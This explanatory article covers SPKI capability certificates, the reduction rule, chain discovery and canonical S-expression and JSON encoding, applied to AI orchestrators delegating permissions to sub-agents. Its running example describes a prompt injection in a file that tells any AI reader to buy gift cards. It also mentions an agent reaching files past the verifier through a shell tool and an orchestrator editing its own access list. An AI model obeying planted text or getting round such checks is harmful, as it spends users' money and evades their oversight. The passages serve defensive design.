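# SPKI-style capability certificates and what an AI agent may delegate to its sub-agents

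## Certificates, least privilege and AI agents that hand out work

Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), designed in the late 1990s, uses digital certificates to grant permissions to cryptographic keys. A key's holder can sign another certificate that passes on all or part of a permission without going back to the owner of the resource. AI agents now also need to pass on permissions. An agent with access to files, mail and money splits a job among sub-agents, each of which needs some of that access. SPKI-style certificates are one candidate for governing this delegation, but the AI agent itself would sign them, which complicates their use.

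### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys, which are long numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. To sign a message, the holder's software computes another number, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A certificate is a signed statement about a key, in a fixed format that software can read.

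The earliest certificates tied keys to names. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) traces the idea to Diffie and Hellman, who in 1976 proposed a public directory of keys, like a telephone book. In a 1978 bachelor's thesis at MIT, Loren Kohnfelder proposed a separately signed record for each name and key, so that people could pass the records around without trusting whoever carried them. Kohnfelder called the record a certificate. The X.509 certificates that web browsers rely on today follow the same approach.

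Ellison and colleagues thought that names were the wrong thing to certify. A program that receives a request has to determine whether the key holder may have what it asks for. The name itself is almost never useful for this, except to look up stored facts about the person. By the late 1990s, people were dealing online with strangers about whom they had no such facts. The argument fits software agents even better than people. A sub-agent that started two seconds ago has no history, so a certificate tying its key to the name "reader-3" doesn't help a mail server decide whether to grant its request.

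An authorization certificate is a signed statement in which one key grants a specified permission to another key, without naming the keyholder. The older method needs two documents, one tying the permission to a name and one tying the name to a key, and an attacker who corrupts either issuer can gain access. If someone later needs to know who held a key, for a log or a lawsuit, a separate record can supply the name. Ellison and colleagues point out that this record needs less protection because access does not depend on it.

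### Access lists and capabilities

There are two basic ways to record who may do what. An access control list is stored with the resource. A file server, for example, holds a list of users and the operations each may perform. With a capability, the requester holds proof of permission and presents it when making a request. An SPKI certificate is a capability issued to a particular key, so a thief who copies the certificate can't use it without the matching private key.

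The case for certificates over lists rests on an example from the US Department of Defense. In it, a firewall guards a network of military machines. If the firewall uses a list, the list must name every person with access, and a second list must control who may edit the first, because nobody in the Army should decide who in the Navy gets in. The nested lists eventually copy the department's whole organization chart into the firewall. With certificates, the firewall holds a single entry, which gives the Secretary of Defense's key the right to delegate all access. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol, without the right to pass it on.

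SPKI therefore keeps only a very short list. The verifier, the component in front of the resource, starts from the owner's entry on that list and follows the certificates from key to key, along what is called the delegation chain, until it reaches the key that made the request. The owner loses some oversight, since subordinates can issue certificates that the owner never sees. Ellison and colleagues accept this because each delegator in the chain "performs a simple task, well understood". A commander knows what a soldier's job requires, but it is much less clear how far the same holds for a language model that hands out permissions in the middle of a task.

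### The history of SPKI

Carl Ellison, then at Intel, wrote *SPKI Certificate Theory* with five co-authors, including Butler Lampson of Microsoft and Ronald Rivest of MIT. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications, released it as an experimental specification in September 1999 and never advanced it further. The design reduces each grant to five fields, called a five-tuple, and one of them, the tag, describes the permission. Certificates are written as S-expressions, nested lists in parentheses that go back to the programming language Lisp. According to *Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) S-Expressions* (Rivest and Eastlake, 2025), Lampson and Rivest developed this version of the notation in 1996 for their own project, the Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure, and refined it when that project merged with SPKI in the first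 half of 1997. The certificates found few users. The best-known deployments were E-speak, a middleware product from Hewlett-Packard, and a security scheme for home networks. Most of the others were closed systems and academic demonstrations. Rivest and Eastlake name two encryption programs, GnuPG and RNP, that still use the notation.

### Least privilege when the program chooses its own steps

The principle of least privilege, a staple of computer security since the 1970s, is that every user and program should have only the permissions its current job requires, so that a mistake or a break-in does limited damage. Applying the principle to an ordinary program is laborious but workable. A payroll program, for example, reads the same tables and writes the same files every month, so its developer can list them before it runs.

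A user asks an AI agent for a result in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps as it runs, often changing them in response to what it finds. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that granting permissions to such an agent in advance conflicts with least privilege. Whoever grants them has to guess what the agent will need, and a guess that lets it finish will usually include more permissions than it needs. South expects that asking the user each time will also fail, because people who face thousands of requests start to approve them by reflex.

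In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that authorization is harder for agents because planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents may all come between the user's request and the final action. A conventional application only has to check whether an authenticated user may access a specific object or carry out a specific transaction. For agents, they propose deciding whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, instead of granting broad trust at the start. That puts the check in the right place, but someone must already have written down what is permitted so that the verifier can check the action against it.

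South warns that agents which start other agents create long chains of permission with no clear mechanism for attenuation, the rule that an agent may pass on the same permission or a narrower one but never a wider one. SPKI has such a mechanism. A tight grant is easier to write for a sub-agent, because its job is usually smaller and better defined than the user's original request. However, the party best informed about that job is the agent that defined it, whose judgement is in doubt.

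### How an agent starts other agents

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a "read file" tool and a path. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* uses the common term "harness" for this software, which manages the session and connects the model to its tools. This separation matters for certificates because the harness can store private keys and sign with them, so the model never needs access to them.

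An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns parts of it to sub-agents. It starts each sub-agent with an ordinary tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator picks a type of sub-agent and writes a message describing the task. The harness then opens a new session with an empty history, and the sub-agent works from the message and sends back a report. Willison (2026), a software developer, described the pattern in March as common across coding agents. By default, Claude Code runs up to 20 sub-agents at once, lets them start their own sub-agents to a depth of three layers, and sets no limit on the total over a session. With this many sub-agents, no user could sensibly approve a separate list of permissions for each.

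By default, a sub-agent in the main products receives roughly what its parent has. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent in Claude Code inherits the main conversation's tools, except for a few that no sub-agent gets, such as the tool for asking the user questions. Most sub-agents run in the background and lose some other built-in tools, but they keep those for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages. They also keep every tool they receive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside services. Cursor's *Subagents* states that sub-agents in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, inherit all of the parent's tools, with an exception for those that run in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, sub-agents in Codex, as of mid-2026, inherit the sandbox policy, which limits what the agent's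 commands can access, and any MCP connections that their own configuration does not mention.

Users can restrict what a sub-agent may do. In Claude Code, the file that defines a type of sub-agent can list allowed or forbidden tools. Codex lets a user mark a custom agent as read-only, and Cursor has a similar setting but documents no tool list. These controls are coarse. If a user adds a single shell command to Claude Code's list of forbidden tools, such as the one for pushing code to a shared repository, the sub-agent loses the entire shell tool. The user can block just that command in the general settings, but the rule then applies to the main conversation and its sub-agents. To block only some uses of a tool for one sub-agent, the user has to attach a script to that sub-agent to inspect each call.

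The narrowing can also fail unnoticed. Claude Code ignores a setting whose name it does not recognize and reports no error in the session, so if a user misspells the name of the tool list, the sub-agent inherits the full set of tools. Session-wide settings can override a sub-agent's definition. If the main conversation runs in a mode that accepts file edits automatically, its sub-agents do too, whatever their own files specify. Codex similarly reapplies the user's live permission changes to each new sub-agent. With certificates, by contrast, a key has no authority until someone signs a certificate for it.

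Credentials follow the same pattern as tools. When a sub-agent's definition in Claude Code refers to an outside service that the session already uses, the sub-agent shares the orchestrator's connection to that service. Any difference between the two agents exists only inside the harness, so the service has to rely on the harness to maintain it. If each agent had its own key and certificate, the service could check that difference itself.

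Some users skip the settings and instead tell the sub-agent in its instructions not to change any files. Microsoft's *Use subagents in Visual Studio Code* cautions that "Instructions alone don't enforce a read-only boundary" and advises choosing tools to suit the role.

### A running example

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to prepare a report and gives it permission to read files under /data/, search the web, send email only to reports@example.com, and spend up to $100. The orchestrator creates two sub-agents, a reader that reads the files and returns a summary, and a mailer that sends the finished report. The orchestrator does the searching and any buying itself. Each agent has its own key pair, which the harness holds, and calls to each tool go through a verifier.

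Under least privilege, the reader should get the files, or better still only the folder that concerns the report, and the mailer should get the one email address. Neither needs to spend money. Under full inheritance, both would have all four permissions. Suppose an outsider has planted a sentence in one of the files telling any AI system that reads it to buy gift cards. A reader with all four permissions might comply, and the verifier in front of the payment tool would accept the request. A reader with only the file permission might also try to buy the cards, but the verifier would reject the request.

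It could still put the suggestion into its summary and lead the orchestrator to buy the cards, which security researchers call a confused deputy problem. A permission is what a verifier will accept directly from a given key. Authority is everything the key holder can bring about, directly or through others, so the reader's authority may well exceed its permissions.

In real tasks, it is also harder to tell which permissions a sub-agent will need. The files might be full of abbreviations, and the orchestrator may not be able to predict whether the reader will need a web search to understand them. Without search permission, the reader may be unable to finish, but if the orchestrator grants it just in case, the job runs smoothly and nobody complains. Excess permissions tend to accumulate in the same way when human administrators grant them.

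A certificate sets a ceiling, the widest permission that its holder may use or pass on. A verifier can in principle check from signed data whether the orchestrator has exceeded that ceiling, for example by giving the reader 200 dollars to spend or files outside /data/, whatever went on in the model. But if the ceiling allows more than the reader needs, the certificate can't make the orchestrator pass on only the files. A certificate that passes on all four permissions has just as valid a signature as one that passes on a single folder, and neither records what the reader needs. Keeping the reader's permissions to what it needs therefore depends on the orchestrator's judgement, which researchers have begun to measure, or on somebody having narrowed the orchestrator's options beforehand.

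## What an SPKI authorization certificate says and how a chain is checked

The verifier decides on a request using five fields from each SPKI authorization certificate and one rule for combining them. *Simple Public Key Certificate*, a draft specification by Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1997), describes the format in detail. A certificate may also contain a comment for human readers or the address of a related certificate, but neither affects what it permits.

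### The five fields

- The issuer is the key that signs the certificate and grants the permission.
- The subject is the key that receives the permission.
- The delegation flag is true if the subject may grant the permission, or part of it, to other keys. If it is false, the subject may only use the permission.
- The tag is an S-expression that describes the permission, such as reading the files in a certain folder. Whoever builds the tool chooses the vocabulary.
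- The validity dates are the moments at which the permission starts and ends.

If the issuer leaves out the flag, it counts as false, so the certificate grants less. But a certificate without an end date never expires, so a harness that writes certificates for an orchestrator should fill in the end date itself.

The subject is a key because a public key uniquely identifies its holder, with no registry needed to keep names apart. Ellison and colleagues add a security reason. In the older two-document method, the issuers may use different naming schemes, and somebody then has to match the names. That person may have to guess, and an attacker can influence the guess.

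SPKI allows a name as the subject only if it is a local name, which a particular key defines for its own use. After checking the signatures, the verifier replaces the name with the keys it stands for before working out what the certificates permit. Whoever controls the name can redefine it later, which moves every permission granted to the name to the new key. This can bypass the delegation flag. Suppose the user grants file access to whatever key the orchestrator calls "reader", with the flag set to false. The orchestrator can still give that access to any key by changing what "reader" means. The running example therefore uses only keys as subjects.

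### Where a chain starts

A verifier accepts only certificate chains that start from its own access list, so a valid signature alone does not grant access. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a certificate that grants another key access to every file on a server, but the certificate has no effect if its issuer never had that permission.

An entry on that list has the same fields as a certificate, except that the issuer is the reserved word "Self", meaning the verifier. The entry needs no signature because the verifier keeps it in protected storage. No central organization has a key that everyone must trust. In the running example, the verifiers for files, web search, email and payments each hold one entry, which gives the user's key full use of that tool and the right to delegate it.

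The user then signs certificates for the orchestrator. Ellison and colleagues recommend one permission per certificate, partly because permissions expire at different times and because a certificate listing all of a holder's permissions amounts to a dossier on that holder. So the orchestrator would hold four certificates, one for each tool.

### The reduction rule

The verifier checks the signature on each certificate and copies the five fields into its own memory as a five-tuple. It then combines the five-tuples two at a time:

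(I1, S1, D1, A1, V1) + (I2, S2, D2, A2, V2) → (I1, S2, D2, A1 ∩ A2, V1 ∩ V2)

Here I is the issuer, S the subject, D the delegation flag, A the tag and V the validity dates. The rule applies only if S1 = I2, D1 is true and neither intersection is empty.

The condition S1 = I2 means that the key passing on the permission is the key that received it. D1 must be true because that key needs the right to delegate. The new tag, A1 ∩ A2, covers only the acts that both tags permit, and SPKI has exact rules for computing it from the text of the two tags. The new validity period runs from the later of the two start dates to the earlier of the two end dates. If the start would fall after the end, the combination fails. The result keeps the second flag, D2, because it determines whether the second subject may delegate.

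Ellison and colleagues present this procedure as an example, mainly to define what the certificates mean. Developers may program the check differently.

### The rule applied to the reader

Call the user's key U, the orchestrator's O and the reader's R. The verifier in front of the files works with these five-tuples:

| Origin | Issuer | Subject | May delegate | Permission | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
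| Verifier's own list | Self | U | yes | read and write any file | always |
| Signed by the user | U | O | yes | read files under /data/ | 09:00–17:00 |
| Signed by the orchestrator | O | R | no | read files under /data/sales/ | 10:00–11:00 |

Combining the list entry with the user's certificate gives (Self, O, yes, read files under /data/, 09:00–17:00). Combining that result with the orchestrator's certificate gives (Self, R, no, read files under /data/sales/, 10:00–11:00), which means R may read the sales folder from 10:00 to 11:00. If R signs a request for a file in that folder, the verifier allows it if it arrives at 10:20 and refuses it if it arrives at 11:05.

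Suppose the orchestrator, by mistake or because a planted instruction misled it, signs a certificate that lets R read any file on the computer from 10:00 to 20:00. The signature is valid and the keys match, but the intersection of "any file" with "files under /data/" is "files under /data/", and the permission ends at 17:00 because the orchestrator's own does. If the reader requests the user's tax return from another folder, the verifier refuses.

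The rule has reduced the reader's permission to the orchestrator's limit and no further, so if /data/ also contains a payroll folder, the reader can open it.

The overly broad certificate also remains in circulation, because the verifier refuses excessive requests but doesn't invalidate the certificate. Suppose that at noon the user signs a second certificate giving the orchestrator access to the whole disk until 20:00. The reader's old certificate combines with the new one, so the reader can now read the whole disk too, although nobody has signed anything new for it. A harness could prevent this by checking each new certificate against the orchestrator's current permissions before signing, but the reduction rule doesn't require this check.

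In other cases the chain fails. If the user permits email only to reports@example.com and the orchestrator gives the mailer a certificate for press@example.com, no message satisfies both restrictions, so the mailer can't send anything. If the reader signs a certificate for a helper, the chain fails because the delegation flag in the reader's own certificate is off. SPKI's designers disagreed about whether such a flag stops a key holder from sharing access.

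### Why a chain cannot widen a permission

For the proof, let A0 be the tag of the list entry and A1, …, An the tags of certificates 1 to n, treating each tag as the set of acts it permits.

1. A chain consisting of the entry alone permits A0.
2. Suppose the first k certificates and the entry together permit A0 ∩ A1 ∩ … ∩ Ak. The rule adds the next certificate by intersecting this set with its tag, which gives A0 ∩ A1 ∩ … ∩ Ak+1.
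3. By induction, the whole chain permits A0 ∩ A1 ∩ … ∩ An.
4. An intersection is a subset of each set in it, so the chain permits nothing outside any of its links, including the narrowest.

The same argument applies to the validity dates. It also shows that links added after the orchestrator's cannot grant more authority than the orchestrator had at that point. The proof makes no assumption about why the orchestrator signed, so it holds whether the model is careful or is following an attacker's instructions.

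It does rest on assumptions about the system around the model, one of which is that a verifier guards every route to the resource. If a verifier guards only the "read file" tool, and the reader also has a shell tool that the operating system allows to open any file on the disk, the reader can get at the payroll folder without presenting a certificate.

The private keys must also stay secret. A reader that obtains the orchestrator's key can sign as the orchestrator, and the verifier can't tell the difference. Keeping the keys in the harness protects them from the model, provided the model has no tool that can read the harness's files or memory. Someone who steals one key is limited to that key's permissions, but a harness that stores every agent's key in one place could leak them all at once.

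The signature scheme must resist forgery, which is the safest of the assumptions if the algorithm is modern and the implementation is sound. The verifier must also compute intersections correctly and have an accurate clock.

Finally, the entry on the verifier's list must be right. If it names the wrong key, every chain built on it is wrong, however carefully the agents delegate. The list also needs protection from the agents. If the orchestrator can edit the file that holds the list, it can add an entry for itself.

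### Permissions from several chains add up

The proof covers one chain at a time, but a key can be the subject of many certificates. *Certificate chain discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (Clarke, Elien and colleagues, 2001) describes these grants as cumulative. A key with two valid chains may do anything that either chain permits. SPKI has no negative certificates, so a permission lasts until some certificate in its chain expires or otherwise becomes invalid.

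An orchestrator therefore can't correct an overly broad certificate by signing a narrower one. If it gives the reader access to all of /data/ at 10:00 and to only /data/sales/ at 10:05, the reader still has access to all of /data/.

A sub-agent can also have more permissions than any single agent that delegated to it. Suppose the user runs two orchestrators, one with access to files and the other with access to email, and both delegate to the same reader. The reader can read the files and send email, although neither orchestrator can do both and each chain obeys the rule. If all of the reader's chains pass through one orchestrator, the reader can't have more permissions than that orchestrator. A harness can ensure this by creating a new key for each sub-agent and accepting certificates for that key from only one parent.

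### Who finds and presents the chain

In SPKI, the requester's software is responsible for collecting the certificates and putting them in order, so the verifier only has to work through the sequence.

Clarke's MIT master's thesis, *SPKI/SDSI HTTP Server / Certificate Chain Discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (2001), describes a working version for the web that used the Netscape browser and the Apache web server. Each exchange took four messages. The browser requested a protected page, and the server rejected the request and sent back the page's access list. The browser then searched the user's certificates for a chain from an entry on the list to the user's key, and repeated the request with a signature and the chain attached. The server checked that the chain was valid and ended at the key that had signed the request, then returned either the page or an error message.

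Local names complicate the search because they can refer to other local names, and a set of certificates can imply names that appear in none of them. Clarke, Elien and colleagues solved this with an algorithm that first discards every certificate that is out of date or too narrow for the request. It then replaces names with keys and drops certificates whose delegation flag is false and whose subject isn't the requester. Finally, it treats the remaining certificates as arrows between keys and looks for a path from "Self" to the requester's key. With n certificates, whose longest subject has length l, the running time grows at worst in proportion to n³l, though Clarke and colleagues expected it to be much faster in practice. In some other designs, including PolicyMaker, an earlier system with a more expressive policy language, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a request is authorized.

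Sub-agents that use only keys hardly need to search for a chain. When the orchestrator creates the reader, the harness can give the reader the orchestrator's own chain with one certificate added at the end. Even with three layers of sub-agents below the orchestrator, the deepest agent would present only four certificates. An agent that has collected certificates from several issuers would need the algorithm, or at least its final step. The search is harder still when certificates are spread over many servers. *Distributed certificate-chain discovery in SPKI/SDSI* (Schwoon, Wang and colleagues, 2005) addresses that case.

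If the search fails, the requester has to ask someone for another certificate. In Clarke and colleagues' example, a patient who can't open her medical records asks the hospital. A sub-agent would ask its orchestrator, which would have another chance to grant too much.

Negative certificates, which forbid access, would not work well in SPKI because the requester chooses which certificates to present. A requester with one certificate that allowed access to the payroll folder and another that forbade it would leave out the second. Having the requester present the certificates does help oversight, because each request arrives with a record of who delegated to whom, which the verifier can log. But the user learns nothing about certificates that no agent has used.

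### What formal studies found

SPKI's designers defined certificates by the procedure for checking them. Several logicians later asked whether that procedure matched a precise definition of delegation.

Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, extended an existing logic of access control with the relation "B speaks for A regarding T", where T is a set of statements. If B makes a statement in T, the verifier may treat A as having made it too. A request such as "read this file" counts as a statement. They proved that if C speaks for B regarding S, and B speaks for A regarding T, then C speaks for A regarding the intersection of S and T. This matches the reduction rule, and they concluded that the rule is sound, meaning that a verifier who follows it never approves a request that the certificates don't justify.

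The holder of two chains can use both when the verifier considers one plain request at a time, though one of their results seems to contradict the point about unions. In their logic, if B speaks for A regarding S and also regarding T, it does not follow that B speaks for A regarding the union of S and T. A single grant over the union also covers statements that mix the two sets, such as "exactly one of these two requests should go ahead", which two separate grants don't cover. Such a verifier never receives a mixed statement, so the result doesn't limit the holder.

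Howell and Kotz also used the logic to test possible extensions, and they warn against adding logical negation to tags. In their semantics, a key that may speak for another regarding a statement may also do so regarding its negation. A key that signed both "send this message" and "it is not the case that this message should be sent" would assert a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the restriction would no longer restrict anything. SPKI avoids the problem because its tags can't express negation. Adding prohibitions to an agent's certificates would require a different semantics.

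They also advise against attaching restrictions to local names. An orchestrator might want to define "mailer" as a certain key only for the purpose of sending email, but their semantics can't support this without undesirable consequences. The orchestrator can instead sign an ordinary authorization certificate for the mailer's key, which has the intended effect.

Other extensions passed the test, including quoting, in which a program that relays requests marks each one with the client it is acting for. A harness that makes calls for twenty agents could use quoting so that the verifier applies each agent's own permissions. But quoting is awkward to combine with restricted delegation, because whoever grants a permission must list which quoted statements it covers.

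In *A logical reconstruction of SPKI*, Halpern and van der Meyden found parts of this account too informal to assess, including its treatment of time and of the delegation flag. They built another logic, in which a key has a permission only if the certificates issued so far imply it. They confirmed that reduction is sound and showed that it is also complete for deciding whether one key may perform one action at one moment, meaning that it finds every such permission the certificates imply.

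The rule isn't enough for broader questions. Suppose one certificate grants a permission for Monday and Tuesday and an otherwise identical one grants it for Wednesday and Thursday. Together they imply a permission from Monday to Thursday, but the rule can't derive it, because intersecting validity periods never lengthens them. Li and Mitchell give a similar example with tags in *Understanding SPKI/SDSI Using First-Order Logic*. A key that has one certificate for reading and writing and another for deleting may read and delete, but no sequence of reductions produces that pair. Halpern and van der Meyden added rules for taking unions and showed that these allow all such implied permissions to be derived, provided that the number of possible keys is large compared with the certificates involved, as it always is in practice.

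The gap matters little for a verifier that checks one tool call at a time, and the incomplete rule errs on the safe side because it misses some permissions but never grants extra ones. But if the reader has separate certificates for /data/sales/ and /data/costs/ and makes a single call that compares a file from each, neither chain covers the whole call. The verifier has to treat the call as two acts and check each against its own chain, or it will refuse something the reader is allowed to do. Software that lists a sub-agent's permissions for a user will understate what the sub-agent can do if it reduces only one chain.

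## Writing a certificate as a canonical S-expression

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. Signing software computes a hash of those bytes, a short number that in practice changes whenever any of them changes, and then signs the hash. If the orchestrator's harness signs a certificate with one space between two words and the verifier checks a copy with two spaces, the check fails, even though both copies grant the same permission. It is more dangerous if two programs interpret the same signed bytes differently. For example, the harness might parse a certificate as covering only /data/sales/ while the verifier accepts it for all of /data/.

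SPKI deals with both problems by using a canonical form. This form gives each structure exactly one byte sequence and is simple enough to leave little room for disagreement about what the bytes contain. Rivest and Eastlake published the current definition, RFC 9804, in June 2025.

### Strings, lists and three forms

An S-expression is either a string of bytes or a parenthesized list of S-expressions. The bytes may represent text, a number, a key or an image, and the notation has no separate types for these. In SPKI, Ellison and colleagues also forbid empty lists and require every list to begin with a string that gives its type, such as "issuer" or "tag".

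Rivest and Eastlake define three forms:

- The advanced form is for people. It allows spaces, line breaks and several notations for the same string. Software doesn't have to support it.
- The canonical form is for signing. Each string consists of its length in bytes, a colon and the bytes themselves, with no spaces between the elements of a list.
- The basic transport form is for sending. It is either the canonical form or a version of it in base64, a code that represents any bytes with 64 printable characters. Braces surround the base64 version.

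### One permission, byte by byte

In the advanced form, the tag for reading files under /data/ is:

```
(tag (tool read_file (* prefix /data/)))
```

Here `(* prefix /data/)` is SPKI's notation for any string that begins with /data/. The canonical form is 47 bytes long:

```
(3:tag(4:tool9:read_file(1:*6:prefix6:/data/)))
```

| Bytes | What the parser does |
|---|---|
| `(` | opens a list |
| `3:tag` | takes 3 bytes as a string |
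| `(` | opens a second list inside the first |
| `4:tool` | takes 4 bytes |
| `9:read_file` | takes 9 bytes |
| `(` | opens a third list |
| `1:*` | takes 1 byte |
| `6:prefix` | takes 6 bytes |
| `6:/data/` | takes 6 bytes |
| `)))` | closes the three lists |

The next byte always determines what the parser does. A parenthesis opens or closes a list, and a digit begins a length. The parser reads the length up to the colon, takes that many bytes without examining them, and never looks ahead or goes back. Ellison and colleagues chose this design to keep the parsing code small. They wrote the lengths in decimal so that developers could still inspect a certificate in a text editor.

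Strings need no escape characters, because the parser uses the byte count before each string to find its end. The folder name `/data/q1 (final)/` becomes `17:/data/q1 (final)/`, and the parser reads the parentheses as part of the string. An attacker might give a file a name that contains closing parentheses followed by a fake tag. If the harness pasted that name into the advanced form without quoting it properly, the name could end the real tag early and start another. In the canonical form, the harness puts the name's byte count before it, so the name remains a single string.

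The length must be in bytes, since a character can take up more than one. The folder /données/ has nine characters but ten bytes in UTF-8, because é takes two. If a harness wrote `9:/données/`, the parser would end the string before the final slash and reject the certificate. Lengths may not begin with a zero, because `06:/data/` would be a second way to write `6:/data/`.

The lengths do make the format harder to describe formally, because the usual notation for grammars can't express the rule that a string has exactly as many bytes as the number in front of it (Petit-Huguenin, 2025, *A Formalization of Symbolic Expressions*). A developer who generates a parser from the published grammar therefore has to add that check by hand. The parser should also limit the lengths it accepts, or an attacker could exhaust the verifier's memory by declaring a string of several gigabytes. Rivest and Eastlake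 list a size limit among the restrictions an application might adopt.

Keys and hashes contain arbitrary bytes that some channels, such as email, may alter. For those channels, the harness can use the base64 version, which for this tag is:

```
{KDM6dGFnKDQ6dG9vbDk6cmVhZF9maWxlKDE6KjY6cHJlZml4NjovZGF0YS8pKSk=}
```

### Two spellings with the same signature

The advanced form offers a great many spellings. Inside quotation marks, a programmer can write the letter o as itself, as `\157`, as `\x6f` or as `\x6F`. By these rules, the word "tool" alone has 192 spellings in quotation marks, even without the line breaks that a parser ignores. The following expression looks quite different from the first example:

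```
( tag
  ("t\x6Fol" 9"read_file" (* |cHJlZml4| #2F646174612F#)) )
```

This version of the expression contains "prefix" in base64, between vertical bars, and /data/ in hexadecimal, between number signs. To convert it to canonical form, software decodes each string to its bytes, writes their length and a colon before them, and drops the spaces between elements. The result is the same 47 bytes as before, so a signature made from either version is valid for both.

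Petit-Huguenin modelled these rules in Idris 2, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the plain, quoted and hexadecimal spellings of a sample string are equivalent. The work also exposed ambiguities in the 1997 text on which RFC 9804 (2025) is based. One base64 example in that text decodes to the intended expression plus a stray zero byte, which would be enough to break a signature. RFC 9804 corrects the example.

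### The complete certificate

The tag is one field of a certificate. With the syntax from the 1998 draft by Ellison and colleagues, the user's grant to the orchestrator might read:

```
(cert
  (issuer (hash sha256 "hash of U"))
  (subject (hash sha256 "hash of O"))
  (propagate)
  (tag (tool read_file (* prefix /data/)))
  (not-before "2026-12-07_09:00:00")
  (not-after "2026-12-07_17:00:00"))
```

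"Hash of U" and "hash of O" stand for the 32-byte hashes of the user's and the orchestrator's public keys. The draft's examples use the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, for which attackers can now produce two inputs with the same hash, so a new system should use a stronger one such as SHA-256. "Propagate" sets the delegation flag to true. Dates are always in Coordinated Universal Time and run from the year down to the second, so the verifier can compare them as plain strings.

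The draft lists the fields in one order but allows others. If the user signed a second certificate with the tag before the subject, it would grant the same permission but have different bytes and a different hash. Each structure has only one canonical form, but two structures can have the same meaning. An attacker still couldn't reorder a signed certificate, because the signature would no longer match. However, software that identifies certificates by their hashes would treat the two as different.

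### Display hints and Unicode

A string may carry a display hint, a note in square brackets about how to show it to a person. With a hint, the folder name might become `[10:text/plain]6:/data/`. The hint is part of the canonical form, so adding one changes the signature.

A hint also complicates comparison. Rivest and Eastlake recommend treating two strings as equivalent only if both their bytes and their hints match, but they let an application ignore the hints. If a string has no hint, software may compare it as though it had the default, application/octet-stream (unspecified binary data). The canonical form neither adds nor removes a default hint, so two strings with the same bytes, one with the default hint and one with no hint, can count as equivalent although their canonical forms differ. In the 1997 text, the default was plain text in the Latin-1 character set, so an old verifier and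 a new one could disagree about whether two strings match. The designer of a tag vocabulary can avoid these problems by forbidding hints, which is another restriction on Rivest and Eastlake's list.

Comparison works on bytes, so "Read_file" and "read_file" are different strings. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent, so two folder names can look the same on screen and still fail to match. Rivest and Eastlake recommend UTF-8 for text but don't require software to convert such variants to one version. If the user's certificate has one variant and the reader's request has the other, the verifier refuses a legitimate request, but the mismatch grants no extra permissions.

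One of their examples contains a mistake of this kind. They intend it to spell "böb" followed by a smiling face, but the bytes they give for the middle letter, C3 B7, encode the division sign ÷ instead of ö, which is C3 B6. A syntax check would not reveal the error because the wrong bytes still form a valid string.

### Signing JSON

Agents' tool calls, and many of the tokens that authorize them, use JSON, a text format made up of named values. In JSON, the same permission could be `{"tool":"read_file","prefix":"/data/"}`. The order of the names has no meaning in JSON, so another program may put "prefix" first. Programs may also write the same number differently, so a spending limit could appear as 100, 100.0 or 1e2.

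*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020; RFC 8785) defines a canonical form for JSON. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the property names and writes each number and string in one fixed way. Signed data remains ordinary JSON that existing tools can read, which simplifies logging and documentation.

The rules are harder to implement than SPKI's. The method stores numbers in JavaScript's floating-point format, which has limited precision, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Numbers that need more range or precision must be written as strings. Rundgren and colleagues leave out the algorithm for writing numbers because it is complex, and refer developers to the code of Google's JavaScript engine. Names must be sorted by their codes in UTF-16, the encoding that JavaScript, Java and .NET use for strings. This order puts a grinning-face emoji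 before a certain Hebrew letter, whereas UTF-8 would put it after. The difference rarely matters, because nearly all names use plain English letters.

Dates are more likely to cause trouble for certificates. Rundgren and colleagues describe a parser that turns the string "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into a date object and later writes it back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z". The time is the same, but the signature no longer matches. A verifier with such a parser could reject valid certificates because it reformatted their expiry dates.

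JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which many agent systems use, avoid canonicalization. The issuer encodes the bytes of the JSON text in a variant of base64 and signs the result. The recipient checks the signature on the text it received and only then decodes it, so spacing, number formats and the order of names can't cause a mismatch. With canonical JSON, the recipient has to parse the data before it can check the signature, which exposes its parser to input from anyone.

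Signing the exact bytes does not guarantee that two programs will interpret them the same way. In `{"tool":"read_file","prefix":"/data/sales/","prefix":"/data/"}`, some parsers keep the first value of `prefix` and some keep the last. If the harness keeps the first, it interprets the grant as covering only the sales folder, while a verifier that keeps the last allows access to all of `/data/`. The signature is valid in both cases. Rundgren and colleagues forbid repeated names, and a JWT system can do the same by using a strict parser.

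S-expressions have ordered lists and no number type, so SPKI software has nothing to sort or round. But the strings "100" and "100.00" have different bytes, and the tag's designer must decide whether they mean the same amount. Ellison and colleagues allow only one tag per certificate, but a certificate with two is still a well-formed S-expression, and its canonical form preserves both. The certificate software therefore has to check for a second tag and reject any certificate that has one.

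### What the encoding contributes

The proof that a chain can't widen a permission depends on the verifier computing intersections correctly, which requires reading each tag as the issuer wrote it. The canonical form makes a correct reading much easier to ensure. Ellison and colleagues recommend storing and sending certificates in this form as well as signing them in it. A verifier that follows this advice can hash the bytes it receives, as with a JWT, and reject anything that isn't canonical. JWTs with a strict JSON parser offer much of the same protection, so the encoding alone is a modest reason to choose SPKI.

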